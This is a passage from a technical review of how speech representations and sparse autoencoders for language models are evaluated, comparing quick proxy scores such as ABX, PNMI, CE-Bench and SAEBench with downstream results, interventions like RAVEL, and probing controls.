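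In another experiment, however, representations with a higher ABX error did give a better language model. When Nguyen, Sagot and Dupoux fed BERT continuous CPC vectors instead of codes, the word score fell from 80% to 60%, even though the vectors have about half the ABX error. They attribute this to irrelevant detail such as the speaker's voice. A classifier choosing among 40 speakers was right 98% of the time with the vectors, but only 34% of the time with the codes. Yet vectors from an earlier stage of CPC brought the word score back up to 77%, although their within-speaker ABX error was 11.5% instead of 3.4%. Their error rose to 18.5% across speakers, so they clearly contain a good deal of speaker information too. The researchers' other explanation fits this result better. BERT had to predict codes made from the later vectors, so when it received those same vectors as input, the task was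 too easy and the network overfitted.

The sSIMI scores on natural recordings are too close to zero to show which part of a system failed. In the challenge results, a random baseline beat the BERT baseline. With 3,753 pairs, a correlation can easily be three points above or below zero by chance, and the BERT baseline scored 2.5. Perfect frame labels did no better, at 2.4, so errors in the units can't be the only problem. The score of 20.2 for phonemes written once shows that the transcriptions contain enough information to learn something about meaning. The choice of layer adds noise, since Nguyen and colleagues used whichever layer and averaging method did best on the development pairs, of which only 309 were natural recordings. Their BERT baseline scored 8.7 on those pairs and 1.8 on the test.

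Nguyen and colleagues also measured the ABX error of each layer inside that BERT model. The fourth layer had a within-speaker error of 47%, close to chance, but the twelfth had an error of 3.3%. The network computes the twelfth layer from the fourth, so the fourth must still hold the information that distinguishes the phonemes, but in a form that the angles between vectors don't show. The fourth layer was also one of the best for word meaning.

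### Contrasting stories for sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers can write pairs of texts without knowing a model's features. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) tests SAEs on 5,000 pairs of stories that GPT-4.1 wrote about 1,000 subjects. In each pair, one story presents the subject in an extreme form and the other presents its opposite. For "computer", the first story is about a machine that solves any problem at great speed, and the second is about a "Null Device" that can't add two numbers.

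The scorer runs both stories through a language model and an SAE and averages the strength of each latent over all the tokens. This gives two lists of numbers, $V_1$ and $V_2$, with an entry for each latent $j$. Let $I_{\text{avg}}$ be the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all story pairs. The two main scores are then

$$\text{contrast} = \max_j \big|V_{1,j} - V_{2,j}\big|, \qquad \text{independence} = \max_j \big|V_{1,j} + V_{2,j} - I_{\text{avg},j}\big|$$

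If three latents have average strengths of 5, 1 and 0 in one story and 1, 1 and 2 in the other, the differences are 4, 0 and 2, so the contrast score is 4. The final score is contrast plus independence, minus 0.25 times a sparsity term.

The paper also describes rescaling by min-max normalisation before taking the maximum. The usual form of this would give every SAE a maximum of exactly 1, but the contrast score in the published example is 109, so the software must do something else. If the scores depend on raw strength, making every latent twice as strong and every dictionary direction half as long would double them without changing what any latent responds to.

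The stories are far from minimal pairs. The one about the Null Device is full of words like "not", "nor" and "no", and it takes place in a dusty corner. The latent with the largest difference might respond to negation or gloomy settings rather than computers. It would still earn a high score, because the scorer never checks what the latent represents. sWUGGY was designed to prevent a similar problem, so counting sounds gives the right answer only half the time. A contrastive test for SAEs could take the same precaution by using stories in which negation, mood and length don't reveal which is which.

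To support their CE-Bench score, Gulko and colleagues compare it with the interpretability scores in SAEBench, which rely on language models to write and check explanations of latents. The two benchmarks ranked the same SAE higher in 77.3% of pairs drawn from 48 SAEs, compared with 70.1% without CE-Bench's sparsity term. The researchers had chosen that term's weight to maximise this agreement, so part of the improvement may come from the tuning. They recommend CE-Bench as a quick filter during development, alongside other measures.

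CE-Bench also involves no intervention, so it can't show whether the language model uses a latent.

### Moving Paris to Asia

Some benchmarks combine minimal pairs with interventions on a model's activations. *CausalGym (2024)* does this for grammar, with sentences that differ in a single property, such as singular or plural. It models its pairs on another test, SyntaxGym, rather than on BLiMP, because both sentences must be grammatical and every BLiMP pair contains an ungrammatical one. If a researcher has found the part of an activation that represents number, copying it from "the dogs" to "the dog" should make the model predict "are" instead of "is".

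Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, added a check that nothing else changes. Their benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. For a city, these are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. To test a supposed "continent" feature, the researchers

1. run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save its activation at the end of "Tokyo";
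2. run it on "Paris is in the continent of", replace only the continent feature in the activation for "Paris" with the value from "Tokyo", and check whether the answer becomes "Asia";
3. make the same replacement with "People in Paris speak" and check that the answer is still "French".

With an SAE, this means encoding both activations, copying the latents for "continent" from one to the other, and decoding the result. If $A_{E'}$ is the second entity's value for the target attribute $A$, and $A^*_E$ is the first entity's value for some other attribute $A^*$, the scores are

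$$\text{Cause} = P(\text{output} = A_{E'}), \qquad \text{Iso} = \underset{A^* \neq A}{\text{average}}\; P(\text{output} = A^*_E), \qquad \text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

Three imaginary interventions show how the scores behave:

| What the intervention changes | Continent | Language | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the continent | Asia | French | 100% | 100% | 100% |
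| Everything about the city | Asia | Japanese | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Nothing | Europe | French | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The sWUGGY pairs test whether a spoken language model gives a real word, such as "brick", a higher probability than an invented one, such as "blick". They don't test whether a given SAE latent contributes to that preference. A latent that is active for "brick" but not for "blick" could be a by-product that later layers ignore. If copying the latent's value from the run on "brick" into the run on "blick" made "blick" more probable, that would be evidence that the latent contributes. Doing the same with unrelated pairs of words would show whether the effect was specific.

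Preference tests are still needed alongside interventions, because a feature can only change answers that the model is able to give. For the same reason, Huang and colleagues mostly used prompts that the model already answered correctly.

They compared several methods on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. Each method used some examples to find the features, and the researchers then tested these on new entities or new prompts:

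| Disentangle score (%) | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a set of directions by training on labelled examples until replacing the activation along those directions changes the target attribute as intended. Huang and colleagues introduced a multi-task version, MDAS, which is also trained to leave the other attributes unchanged. Replacing the whole activation scores less than the 50% in the imaginary example because the model sometimes gives neither city's answer.

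The SAE also scores below the 50% that an intervention with no effect would get. This provides no evidence that the SAE separates attributes well, though its latents may still have had some effect, since the average could combine a moderate Cause score with a moderate Iso score. The comparison also disadvantages SAEs. MDAS trains directly on the two goals that the benchmark measures, whereas an SAE learns without labels, and a classifier then picks the latents for each attribute. Decoding also introduces reconstruction error, which can disturb other attributes even if the right latents change. MDAS needed about 4% of the dimensions, roughly 160 out of 4,096, so its success doesn't show that each attribute has a single direction.

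None of the five supervised methods could change a city's country without often changing its language, or its latitude without often changing its longitude, although language and continent could be separated. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model itself may not keep the difficult pairs of attributes separate, in which case no method could reach 100%. A low score might therefore reflect the method or the model. In the speech challenges, the gold transcription provided a topline with zero ABX error, so the organisers knew that a perfect score was possible. RAVEL has no such topline, because nobody knows how separately Llama 2 stores a city's attributes.

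## Do quick scores predict usefulness? Two speech studies that disagree

Researchers have to train a language model on the units before they can get a sWUGGY score. An ABX score takes minutes, so it would save a lot of work if it predicted the slower results. Algayres, Zaiem and colleagues concluded in *Evaluating the reliability of acoustic speech embeddings* (2020) that neither ABX nor MAP predicts practical performance well enough to choose between similar systems. In the 2025 paper that introduced SpidR, Poli and colleagues concluded that ABX is a reliable guide.

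### Counting how often a sound recurs

Algayres and colleagues studied embeddings that turn a stretch of speech of any length into a vector of fixed size. Their practical task was to estimate how often each stretch recurs in a corpus, meaning how many times the same sequence of phonemes occurs. With text, a program can simply count. Without it, the program has to judge from how crowded the space around a vector is. It finds the $k$ nearest vectors, at distances $d_1, \dots, d_k$, and adds up

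$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-\beta d_i^2}$$

A very close neighbour adds almost 1 to the total and a distant one almost nothing. With β = 1, neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 2 and 3 contribute 0.99, 0.96, 0.02 and 0.00, so the estimate is about two. The team considered 2,000 neighbours and, for each embedding, chose the β that spread the estimates most widely. An embedding's score is R², the share of the variation in the true log frequencies that its estimates account for.

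They tested 17 embedding methods on five collections of speech, two in English and one each in French, Mandarin and Xitsonga. These are some of the averages:

| | ABX error (%) | MAP (%) | Frequency task, R² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topline made from gold phoneme labels | 0.1 | 88.9 | 85.1 |
| Best supervised network at the task | 2.3 | 24.2 | 61.0 |
| Supervised network with the best ABX and MAP | 1.5 | 43.6 | 59.0 |
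| Autoencoder | 4.6 | 13.6 | 59.4 |
| Averaged acoustic features, no learning | 10.3 | 22.8 | 43.2 |
| Worst self-supervised network at the task | 7.6 | 11.0 | 13.8 |

With the topline excluded, ABX error accounted for 53% of the variation in task scores between methods (R² = 0.53), and MAP accounted for 34%. The two quick scores shared only 45% of their variation, although both measure whether recordings of the same thing lie close together.

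The autoencoder shows the clearest mismatch between MAP and performance on the frequency task. It learns to compress a stretch of speech into one vector and rebuild the speech from it, without being told which stretches match. It came 14th of 16 methods on MAP but second on the task. One of the supervised networks had three times its MAP and did no better on the task.

Surprisingly, ABX did better than MAP here. The frequency estimate uses one value of β for the whole corpus, so it should work best when a given distance means the same thing for every word. That consistency improves a method's MAP score but not its ABX score. However, with only 16 methods, many of which share parts, the difference between 53% and 34% could be chance.

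The practical task can also give erratic results. On French, two versions of the autoencoder differed only in their input acoustic features. They had similar ABX errors (2.9% and 4.1%) and similar MAP scores (3.9% and 5.4%), but one accounted for 57% of the variation in frequency and the other for 1%. Algayres and colleagues don't explain the difference. The value of β may have suited one version and not the other, in which case the poor result is partly due to the estimator rather than the embedding.

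### Predicting what a language model will learn

Poli and colleagues compared speech units with the language models trained on them. Besides ABX, they used phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI), which measures how much a unit reveals about the phoneme being spoken. If $y$ is the phoneme and $z$ the unit, then

$$\mathrm{PNMI} = \frac{I(y;z)}{H(y)} = 1 - \frac{H(y \mid z)}{H(y)}$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the phoneme before seeing the unit, $H(y \mid z)$ is the uncertainty after seeing it, and $I(y;z)$ is the difference between them. Suppose four phonemes are equally common, so identifying one takes two bits. If each unit narrows the choice to two equally likely phonemes, one bit of uncertainty remains and PNMI is 0.5.

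PNMI penalizes a system less than ABX does when a phoneme has several units. If a vowel has a dozen units that never occur with any other phoneme, each unit still identifies the vowel perfectly, but ABX on unit numbers treats two recordings of that vowel as different whenever their units differ. Splitting units further never lowers PNMI, and giving every frame its own unit raises it to a perfect 1. Using more units can therefore inflate PNMI, so comparisons are fair only between systems with the same number of units. Poli and colleagues used 256 for each system in their main comparison.

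They trained a separate language model on the units from each intermediate layer of HuBERT and SpidR, and correlated unit quality with the language models' scores. They concluded that unit quality strongly predicts those scores, and recommended ABX and PNMI for developing speech models faster.

They also acknowledge that this analysis doesn't capture differences between models well, and that SpidR's final layers, which do badly on most of the measures, affect the correlations. A few very poor layers can produce a strong correlation even when a score can't rank the good layers correctly.

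Their comparison of different models is a better test of whether ABX can choose between systems. It covers nine sets of units, of which these are seven (the other two come from the team's own reimplementation of DinoSR, the model that SpidR builds on):

| | ABX error (%) | PNMI | sWUGGY (%) | sBLIMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpidR, codebook | 6.31 | 0.602 | 69.78 | 58.10 |
| WavLM, *k*-means | 7.01 | 0.667 | 69.74 | 56.60 |
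| SpidR, *k*-means | 7.20 | 0.636 | 71.89 | 59.48 |
| HuBERT, *k*-means | 7.32 | 0.637 | 65.50 | 55.60 |
| DinoSR, codebook | 7.92 | 0.620 | 60.10 | 57.04 |
| wav2vec 2.0, *k*-means | 9.33 | 0.609 | 62.29 | 53.34 |
| DinoSR, *k*-means | 10.87 | 0.558 | 56.69 | 54.32 |

Codebook units are labels that the network learns to predict during its own training, while *k*-means units come from clustering its vectors afterwards.

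Across all nine sets, ABX error accounts for about 67% of the variation in sWUGGY scores, and PNMI for about 47%. The ABX figure is not far above the 53% that Algayres and colleagues found for a different task, so the two groups disagree more about whether ABX predicts well enough than about how well it predicts. Poli and colleagues use it to choose a layer within a network, where some layers are far worse than others, while Algayres and colleagues wanted to choose the best of several models.

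### Broad differences and close rivals

The studies could both be right if quick scores can distinguish a good system from a bad one but not from a slightly better one. Nine sets of units make 36 pairs, and in 30 of them the set with the lower ABX error also has the higher sWUGGY score. This holds for 21 of the 23 pairs whose ABX errors differ by more than one point, but for only 9 of the 13 pairs whose errors are closer.

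SpidR's two sets of units are one of the close pairs that ABX misranks. The codebook units have the lower ABX error (6.31% against 7.20%), but the *k*-means units give better word and grammar scores. PNMI ranks these two sets correctly but misranks a pair with a larger difference in quality. SpidR's codebook units have a slightly lower PNMI than wav2vec 2.0's units, but their word score is more than seven points higher.

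The 2020 results partly fit the same idea. The six supervised networks all scored between 50% and 61% on the frequency task, and within that group ABX error had almost no relation to the task score. The six self-supervised networks ranged from 14% to 57%, and MAP ranked them in the same order as the task scores. But the autoencoder doesn't fit, since its MAP was 29 points below that of a supervised network with nearly the same task score. A large difference in a quick score is therefore safer evidence when the systems are of the same kind.

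It also matters what the system is for. Poli and colleagues fine-tuned SpidR and DinoSR for speech recognition, using one hour of transcribed speech, and compared them with published results for HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0:

| | ABX error of the original vectors (%) | Words wrong after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SpidR | 3.66 | 29.5 |
| HuBERT | 4.01 | 20.6 |
| DinoSR | 4.72 | 18.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.25 | 24.5 |

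Both columns are for clean recordings, and the ABX errors are across speakers. SpidR has the lowest ABX error but makes the most mistakes after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning uses labels and changes the network's weights, so it can bring out phonetic information that has little effect on the distances ABX compares. A language model trained on discrete units, however, can only use the information that the clustering kept.

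*Kanade* (2026), which introduces another way of turning speech into tokens, reports a similar mismatch. Its tokens scored noticeably better on sWUGGY than those of audio codecs with similar ABX errors. The paper concludes that ABX and PNMI may not be enough to judge tokens for language modelling.

Even a practical test can mislead if its conditions differ from those of real use. In *Multilingual Acoustic Word Embeddings For Zero-Resource Languages*, Jacobs (2023) built a system that searches Swahili radio for hate speech by comparing embeddings with recorded examples of keywords. The system did worse in development tests than a speech recogniser trained on five minutes of labelled Swahili, but on real broadcasts it nearly matched one trained on 30 hours.

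### Eight scores for one dictionary

SAE researchers have relied on a quick score of their own, reconstruction error at a given number of active latents. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to find out whether improvements in it carry over to anything else. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. They then scored them in eight ways:

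- Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts text with the rebuilt activations.
- Automated interpretability measures how well a language model can describe a latent. It writes a description from examples, then uses it to predict which other texts make the latent fire.
- Sparse probing measures how well a few latents identify a labelled concept, and the absorption score measures how often a general latent misses its own cases.
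- RAVEL tests whether changing one attribute of a city, say, leaves the others alone.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has confused two properties, such as profession and gender. Researchers switch off the latents for gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class.
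- Unlearning tests whether suppressing biology-related latents makes the model worse at biology questions but not at others.

The Matryoshka design shows why one score is not enough. It trains nested dictionaries, so that a small set of general latents has to work without the more specialised ones. With fewer than 100 latents active, it came fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction, so a team choosing by reconstruction alone would have rejected it. Yet at the sparsity levels researchers normally use, it did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL.

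The scores also conflict on dictionary size. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability but made absorption worse, though only slightly for the Matryoshka design. They also made SCR worse for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise against merging the scores into one number, since the weights would be arbitrary.

They say their result shows that gains on proxy scores don't reliably improve practical performance. The evidence is limited, because most of the eight measures are proxies too. Unlearning is the most practical of them, but Gemma 2 2B had enough knowledge for a meaningful test on only one of the existing test sets. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR also disappeared on Pythia-160M. The researchers suspect that the smaller model represents concepts like professions less clearly, so a change in scores between models may reflect the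 test as much as the SAEs.

Chanin tested whether SAEBench also distinguishes very different SAEs better than similar ones. He trained four very different SAEs, two Matryoshka and two of a simpler design called BatchTopK, with either 50 or 100 active latents. He also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested levels, each from three random starting points. For each group, he measured how closely the benchmark's scores agreed on a ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average agreement was 0.44 for the very different SAEs and 0.08 for the similar ones.

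Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences among the similar SAEs that were clearly distinguishable from chance, and four of the seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including one version of sparse probing, each of the three random starts gave a different winner. A researcher who ran the comparison once would have reported a best design, but a second run could easily have given a different one.

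Some of the noise comes from the scoring itself. Chanin scored the same SAE five times and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. For automated interpretability, which averaged 0.839, two scores had to differ by 0.016. For TPP with 50 latents switched off, which averaged 0.094, they had to differ by 0.083, nearly as much as the average itself. TPP with 500 latents switched off is less noisy, but its scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer.

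Agreement between scores is also weaker evidence than a correlation with a practical result, because the scores could share a bias. The speech studies at least compared ABX with performance on a task that researchers wanted a system to do.

### Does an interpretable dictionary steer better?

Steering a language model is one practical use of an SAE. A researcher scales a latent's direction by a chosen strength and adds it to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. For example, a model steered with a latent for cake might say that it likes cake when asked about its favourite food.

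Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are more useful. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, using five designs at six sparsity levels on each of three language models. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score.

For steering, they used 100 described latents from each SAE and ten ordinary instructions. They tried six strengths, chose the best on five of the instructions and tested it on the other five. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read as fluent text ($F$). The score combines these as a harmonic mean:

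$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer that ignores the concept scores zero, however fluent it is. Strengthening a latent until the text becomes incoherent doesn't help the score either.

The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Kendall's τ is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

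The relationship depended heavily on sparsity. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents, but −0.22 among those with about 520. Each figure comes from only 15 SAEs, and the true correlation in the second group could easily be zero. Interpretability was not a strong predictor even across a broad range of designs and sparsity levels, which suggests that the difficulty is not limited to comparing close rivals.

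Most latents were poor at steering, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2 for the three language models. So Wang and colleagues looked for latents that steer well. They strengthened one latent at a time, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token, and kept the latents that produced large changes. Among these, average steering scores rose to between 0.29 and 0.40, and the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

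Wang and colleagues' comparison shows that an SAE's overall interpretability doesn't predict how well its selected latents steer. It doesn't establish their conclusion that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, for the latents that steer best. The interpretability score is for the whole SAE, so the selected latents could be more or less interpretable than the rest. The selection may also have added noise, since the team tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept whichever steered best.

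### Similar scores, different latents

Researchers who use an SAE to study a model want to make claims about particular latents, so a good average score is not enough. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) checked whether SAEs with similar scores contain the same latents. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE of the same design trained on 500 million. They did this for four designs and three language models.

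Many of the scores hardly depended on the amount of data. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B, of the original ReLU design, scored 0.712 on automated interpretability with 500 million activations and 0.703 with 5 million. With less data, its RAVEL score rose slightly, from 0.641 to 0.657, but its sparse probing score fell from 0.805 to 0.756.

To compare the latents themselves, the team paired each latent in the smaller-data SAE with one in the reference so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They did this twice, once using the directions that the SAE reads from (its encoder) and once using those it writes to (its decoder). They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was above 0.7 each time. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

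| Training activations | Same partner, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK | Same partner, ReLU | Shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.61% | 2.20% | 76.15% | 28.42% |
| 25 million | 80.15% | 16.94% | 83.06% | 41.13% |
| 50 million | 83.47% | 28.86% | 85.28% | 47.26% |

Even with little data, most latents have an identifiable partner in the reference, but the two can respond to quite different things. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent trained on less data responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative words, often followed by "than".

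The study has no control in which a second SAE is trained on all 500 million activations from a different random seed, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from having less data. According to Chanin, Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of features are shared between training runs that differ only in random seed. They used different models and SAEs, but their result suggests that BatchTopK's 29% might not rise much with more data.

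The shared percentages may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues publish, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries. With thousands of possible positions, this would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs trained from different random weights might share fewer latents.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, two SAEs will learn the same latents under certain conditions, including that the training objective has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, and that training finds it. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data can't help. Research they cite suggests that this happens, since the latents that change between runs tend to lie within subspaces that stay the same. The SAEs would then learn the same subspace but divide it along different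 directions, much as rotating a set of speech vectors changes every coordinate but not the ABX error.

If a latent does not reproduce across independent SAEs, that is therefore a reason not to treat it as a feature of the model, whatever the SAE's benchmark scores. If it does reproduce, that is weaker evidence that it is a feature, because the sparsity penalty can favour a latent halfway between two features in every run. Independent SAEs could then all learn that latent even though the model represents the two features separately.

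## Probing for words: what a trained classifier shows

A latent that appears in every training run still needs an interpretation. If labelled examples exist, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from a representation. ABX deliberately avoids training a classifier, but a probe can find information that barely affects the distances between representations, so speech researchers use both.

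### Does HuBERT represent words or only sounds?

The spoken word "cat" has a meaning and is also a sequence of three sounds. A probe could identify most words even if the network encoded only their sounds, because few words have the same sequence of sounds. A successful word probe is therefore weak evidence that the network represents words.

Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, tried to separate the two possibilities. They ran HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 on English audiobook recordings and used gold transcriptions to label each frame with its phoneme and its word. The labels included 8,217 different words. They then trained a linear probe to identify the word from a single frame. For each word, the probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers the model produces for that frame, and it chooses the word with the highest total. In the best layers (9 and 10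 of HuBERT's 12, and 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0's), the probe was right slightly more than 90% of the time.

A frame covers 20 milliseconds and a phoneme lasts about 65 on average, so the network must have mixed in information from the surrounding speech. To find out whether this was more than the neighbouring sounds, Huo and Dunbar subtracted the part of each frame that they could predict from its phoneme:

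$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{m}_p$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the frame's vector, $p$ is its phoneme, and $\mathbf{m}_p$ is a ridge regression's prediction, which is close to the average of all frames with that phoneme. If a frame is (5, 2) and its phoneme's average is (4, 0), the remainder is (1, 2). After the subtraction, all phonemes have roughly the same average, so a linear probe has little to separate them by.

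Huo and Dunbar repeated this with pairs of phonemes (the current one plus the one before or after it) and with triphones. They left out cases like "bag" when they estimated the averages, because the triphone around the vowel is the whole word and subtracting its average would remove the word as well.

### When cleaning adds information

They checked the subtraction by training another probe to identify phonemes from what was left. Always guessing the most common phoneme would be right 11.6% of the time.

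| Phoneme accuracy (%) | HuBERT, before layer 1 | HuBERT, layer 9 | wav2vec 2.0, layer 8 | wav2vec 2.0, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 46 | 86 | 84 | 74 |
| After subtracting phonemes | 78 | 28 | 27 | 51 |
| The same, without standardisation | 100 | 58 | 53 | 99 |

In the layers that matter for words, accuracy fell from about 86% to 28%. Most of the remaining accuracy comes from excluding single-phoneme words. When Huo and Dunbar included them, accuracy dropped below 16% in the first ten layers of both networks.

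The last row shows results without standardisation, which shifts and rescales every coordinate to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Without this step, the probe recovered phonemes almost perfectly from some supposedly cleaned layers. Before HuBERT's first layer, accuracy even rose from 46% to 100%, so the cleaning had made the phonemes easier for the probe to recover.

This can happen because the subtraction uses the phoneme labels. Suppose one coordinate is 5 in every frame, so it carries no information about the phoneme. If the regression predicts 4.9 for one phoneme and 4.8 for another, the subtraction leaves 0.1 and 0.2, and a probe can separate the two perfectly. Huo and Dunbar suggest another cause, that frames are spread around their average differently for each phoneme, but subtracting an average doesn't change the spread, so this would not easily explain a rise. Anyone who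 removes known information from a language model's activations in this way should train a new probe to check that the information is gone.

### What survives in longer words

Subtracting phonemes hardly changed the word probe's results, and subtracting pairs lowered them slightly more in the early layers. Subtracting triphones caused a large drop in most layers. The drop was smaller in the best layers, where accuracy fell substantially for words of three to six phonemes but stayed well above the level of guessing. Always choosing the most common word of the right length would be correct 14.9% of the time for three phonemes, 0.4% for four and 0.1% for five. Choosing the most common word for each triphone would be correct 50.3% of the time, so even if the triphone had leaked back into the cleaned vectors, it could not account for the whole result.

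Huo and Dunbar conclude that the networks encode words partly independently of short sound sequences, which they think strongly suggests that the networks represent words as units. They concede that a network might instead encode enough sounds from further away for a probe to work out the word, without representing the word itself. Choi and colleagues' finding that HuBERT keeps neighbouring sounds in separate directions makes this plausible. Subtracting longer sequences wouldn't show which explanation is right, because most of them are too rare for a reliable average.

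The testing procedure may also have inflated the accuracy. Huo and Dunbar used five-fold cross-validation, which trains the probe on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, once for each fifth. A probe can't predict a word that is missing from its training data. The data has 8,217 different words in about five hours of speech, so many of them, especially long ones, will occur only once. An accuracy above 90% therefore suggests that frames from the same spoken word ended up in both the training and test parts. Those frames share a speaker and a sentence, so the probe could partly be recognising the passage.

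In their second experiment, which didn't involve a probe, they cut speech into word-like fragments wherever neighbouring frames differed sharply, then sorted the fragments into 13,967 clusters. Subtracting phonemes from HuBERT's ninth layer beforehand lowered the edit distance between fragments in the same cluster from 0.508 to 0.463, so the clusters matched real words better. But with the boundary settings that best suited the original vectors, the distance fell only from 0.443 to 0.439. Subtracting triphones raised the distance (to 0.556 with the first settings), perhaps because local sequences of sounds help to locate word boundaries.

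Clustering relies on distances between vectors, as ABX does, so unlike a probe it can't learn to ignore their phonetic part. That may be why removing phonetic information helped clustering but not the probe. Removing it requires phoneme labels, so the procedure can't yet be used to find words in an untranscribed language.

### A different probe, a different winner

Probe results also depend on the kind of probe. Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023), in *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, compared nine speech models on seven tasks, then replaced the probes and ranked the models again. For speech recognition on audiobooks, the two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.56 for conversational English, 0.34 for recognising emotions and 0.15 for Basque. The audiobook rankings may have agreed because the models had been trained on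 this collection or similar material.

In emotion recognition, for example, changing the probe changed the ranking of the models. The simpler probe averaged all the frames of a recording and applied a linear classifier. With this probe, the large version of each of four models beat its smaller version. With a bigger neural network as the probe, the smaller version won in three of the four cases. The simpler probe had drawn almost entirely on the models' upper layers, whereas the bigger one also used lower layers.

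Zaiem and colleagues recommend larger probes because they usually gave better results in their tests, and the improvements carried over to new datasets. The same probes nearly always did worse when trained on plain spectrograms than on the speech models' representations, so the probes alone didn't account for the results. These findings are a good reason to use larger probes when choosing a model for a practical system. They are less helpful for finding out what a model represents, since a larger probe can learn more of the task on its own.

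ABX does not require choosing a probe, which Poli and colleagues consider an advantage. But when Zaiem and colleagues tested it as a replacement for probes, its rank correlation with speech recognition on conversations was only 0.48. HuBERT Large had the lowest ABX error of the nine models but ranked seventh at recognition. Zaiem and colleagues regard ABX as a kind of low-capacity probe whose results depend on the choice of distance instead of network.

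### Random tags as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. Their main example was labelling each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a preposition and "ran" as a plural noun. Knowledge of grammar is useless here, so the probe has to memorise the tags word by word. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

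$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. These are the results for its first layer:

| | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Probe with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Probe with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

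All three probes do equally well on real tags, but the large probe can memorise nearly any tagging, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% on the second), but its selectivity was higher there (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, and that it uses the word's identity as a shortcut.

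*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this objection, because the same linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right from the first layer and 65.2% from the second. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the representation. A probe that succeeds only with great effort then gets a worse score, and researchers don't have to tune its size.

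Later studies have adapted the control to test for specific shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning would work when patched into a language model. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the real probes beat this control by an average of about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

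The same idea would help with Huo and Dunbar's word probe. Each occurrence of a word could get its own random label, so that one "cat" is labelled "river" and the next "table". If a probe trained on some frames of each occurrence could correctly label the remaining frames, it would be recognising particular passages rather than words.

### All the latents or only one

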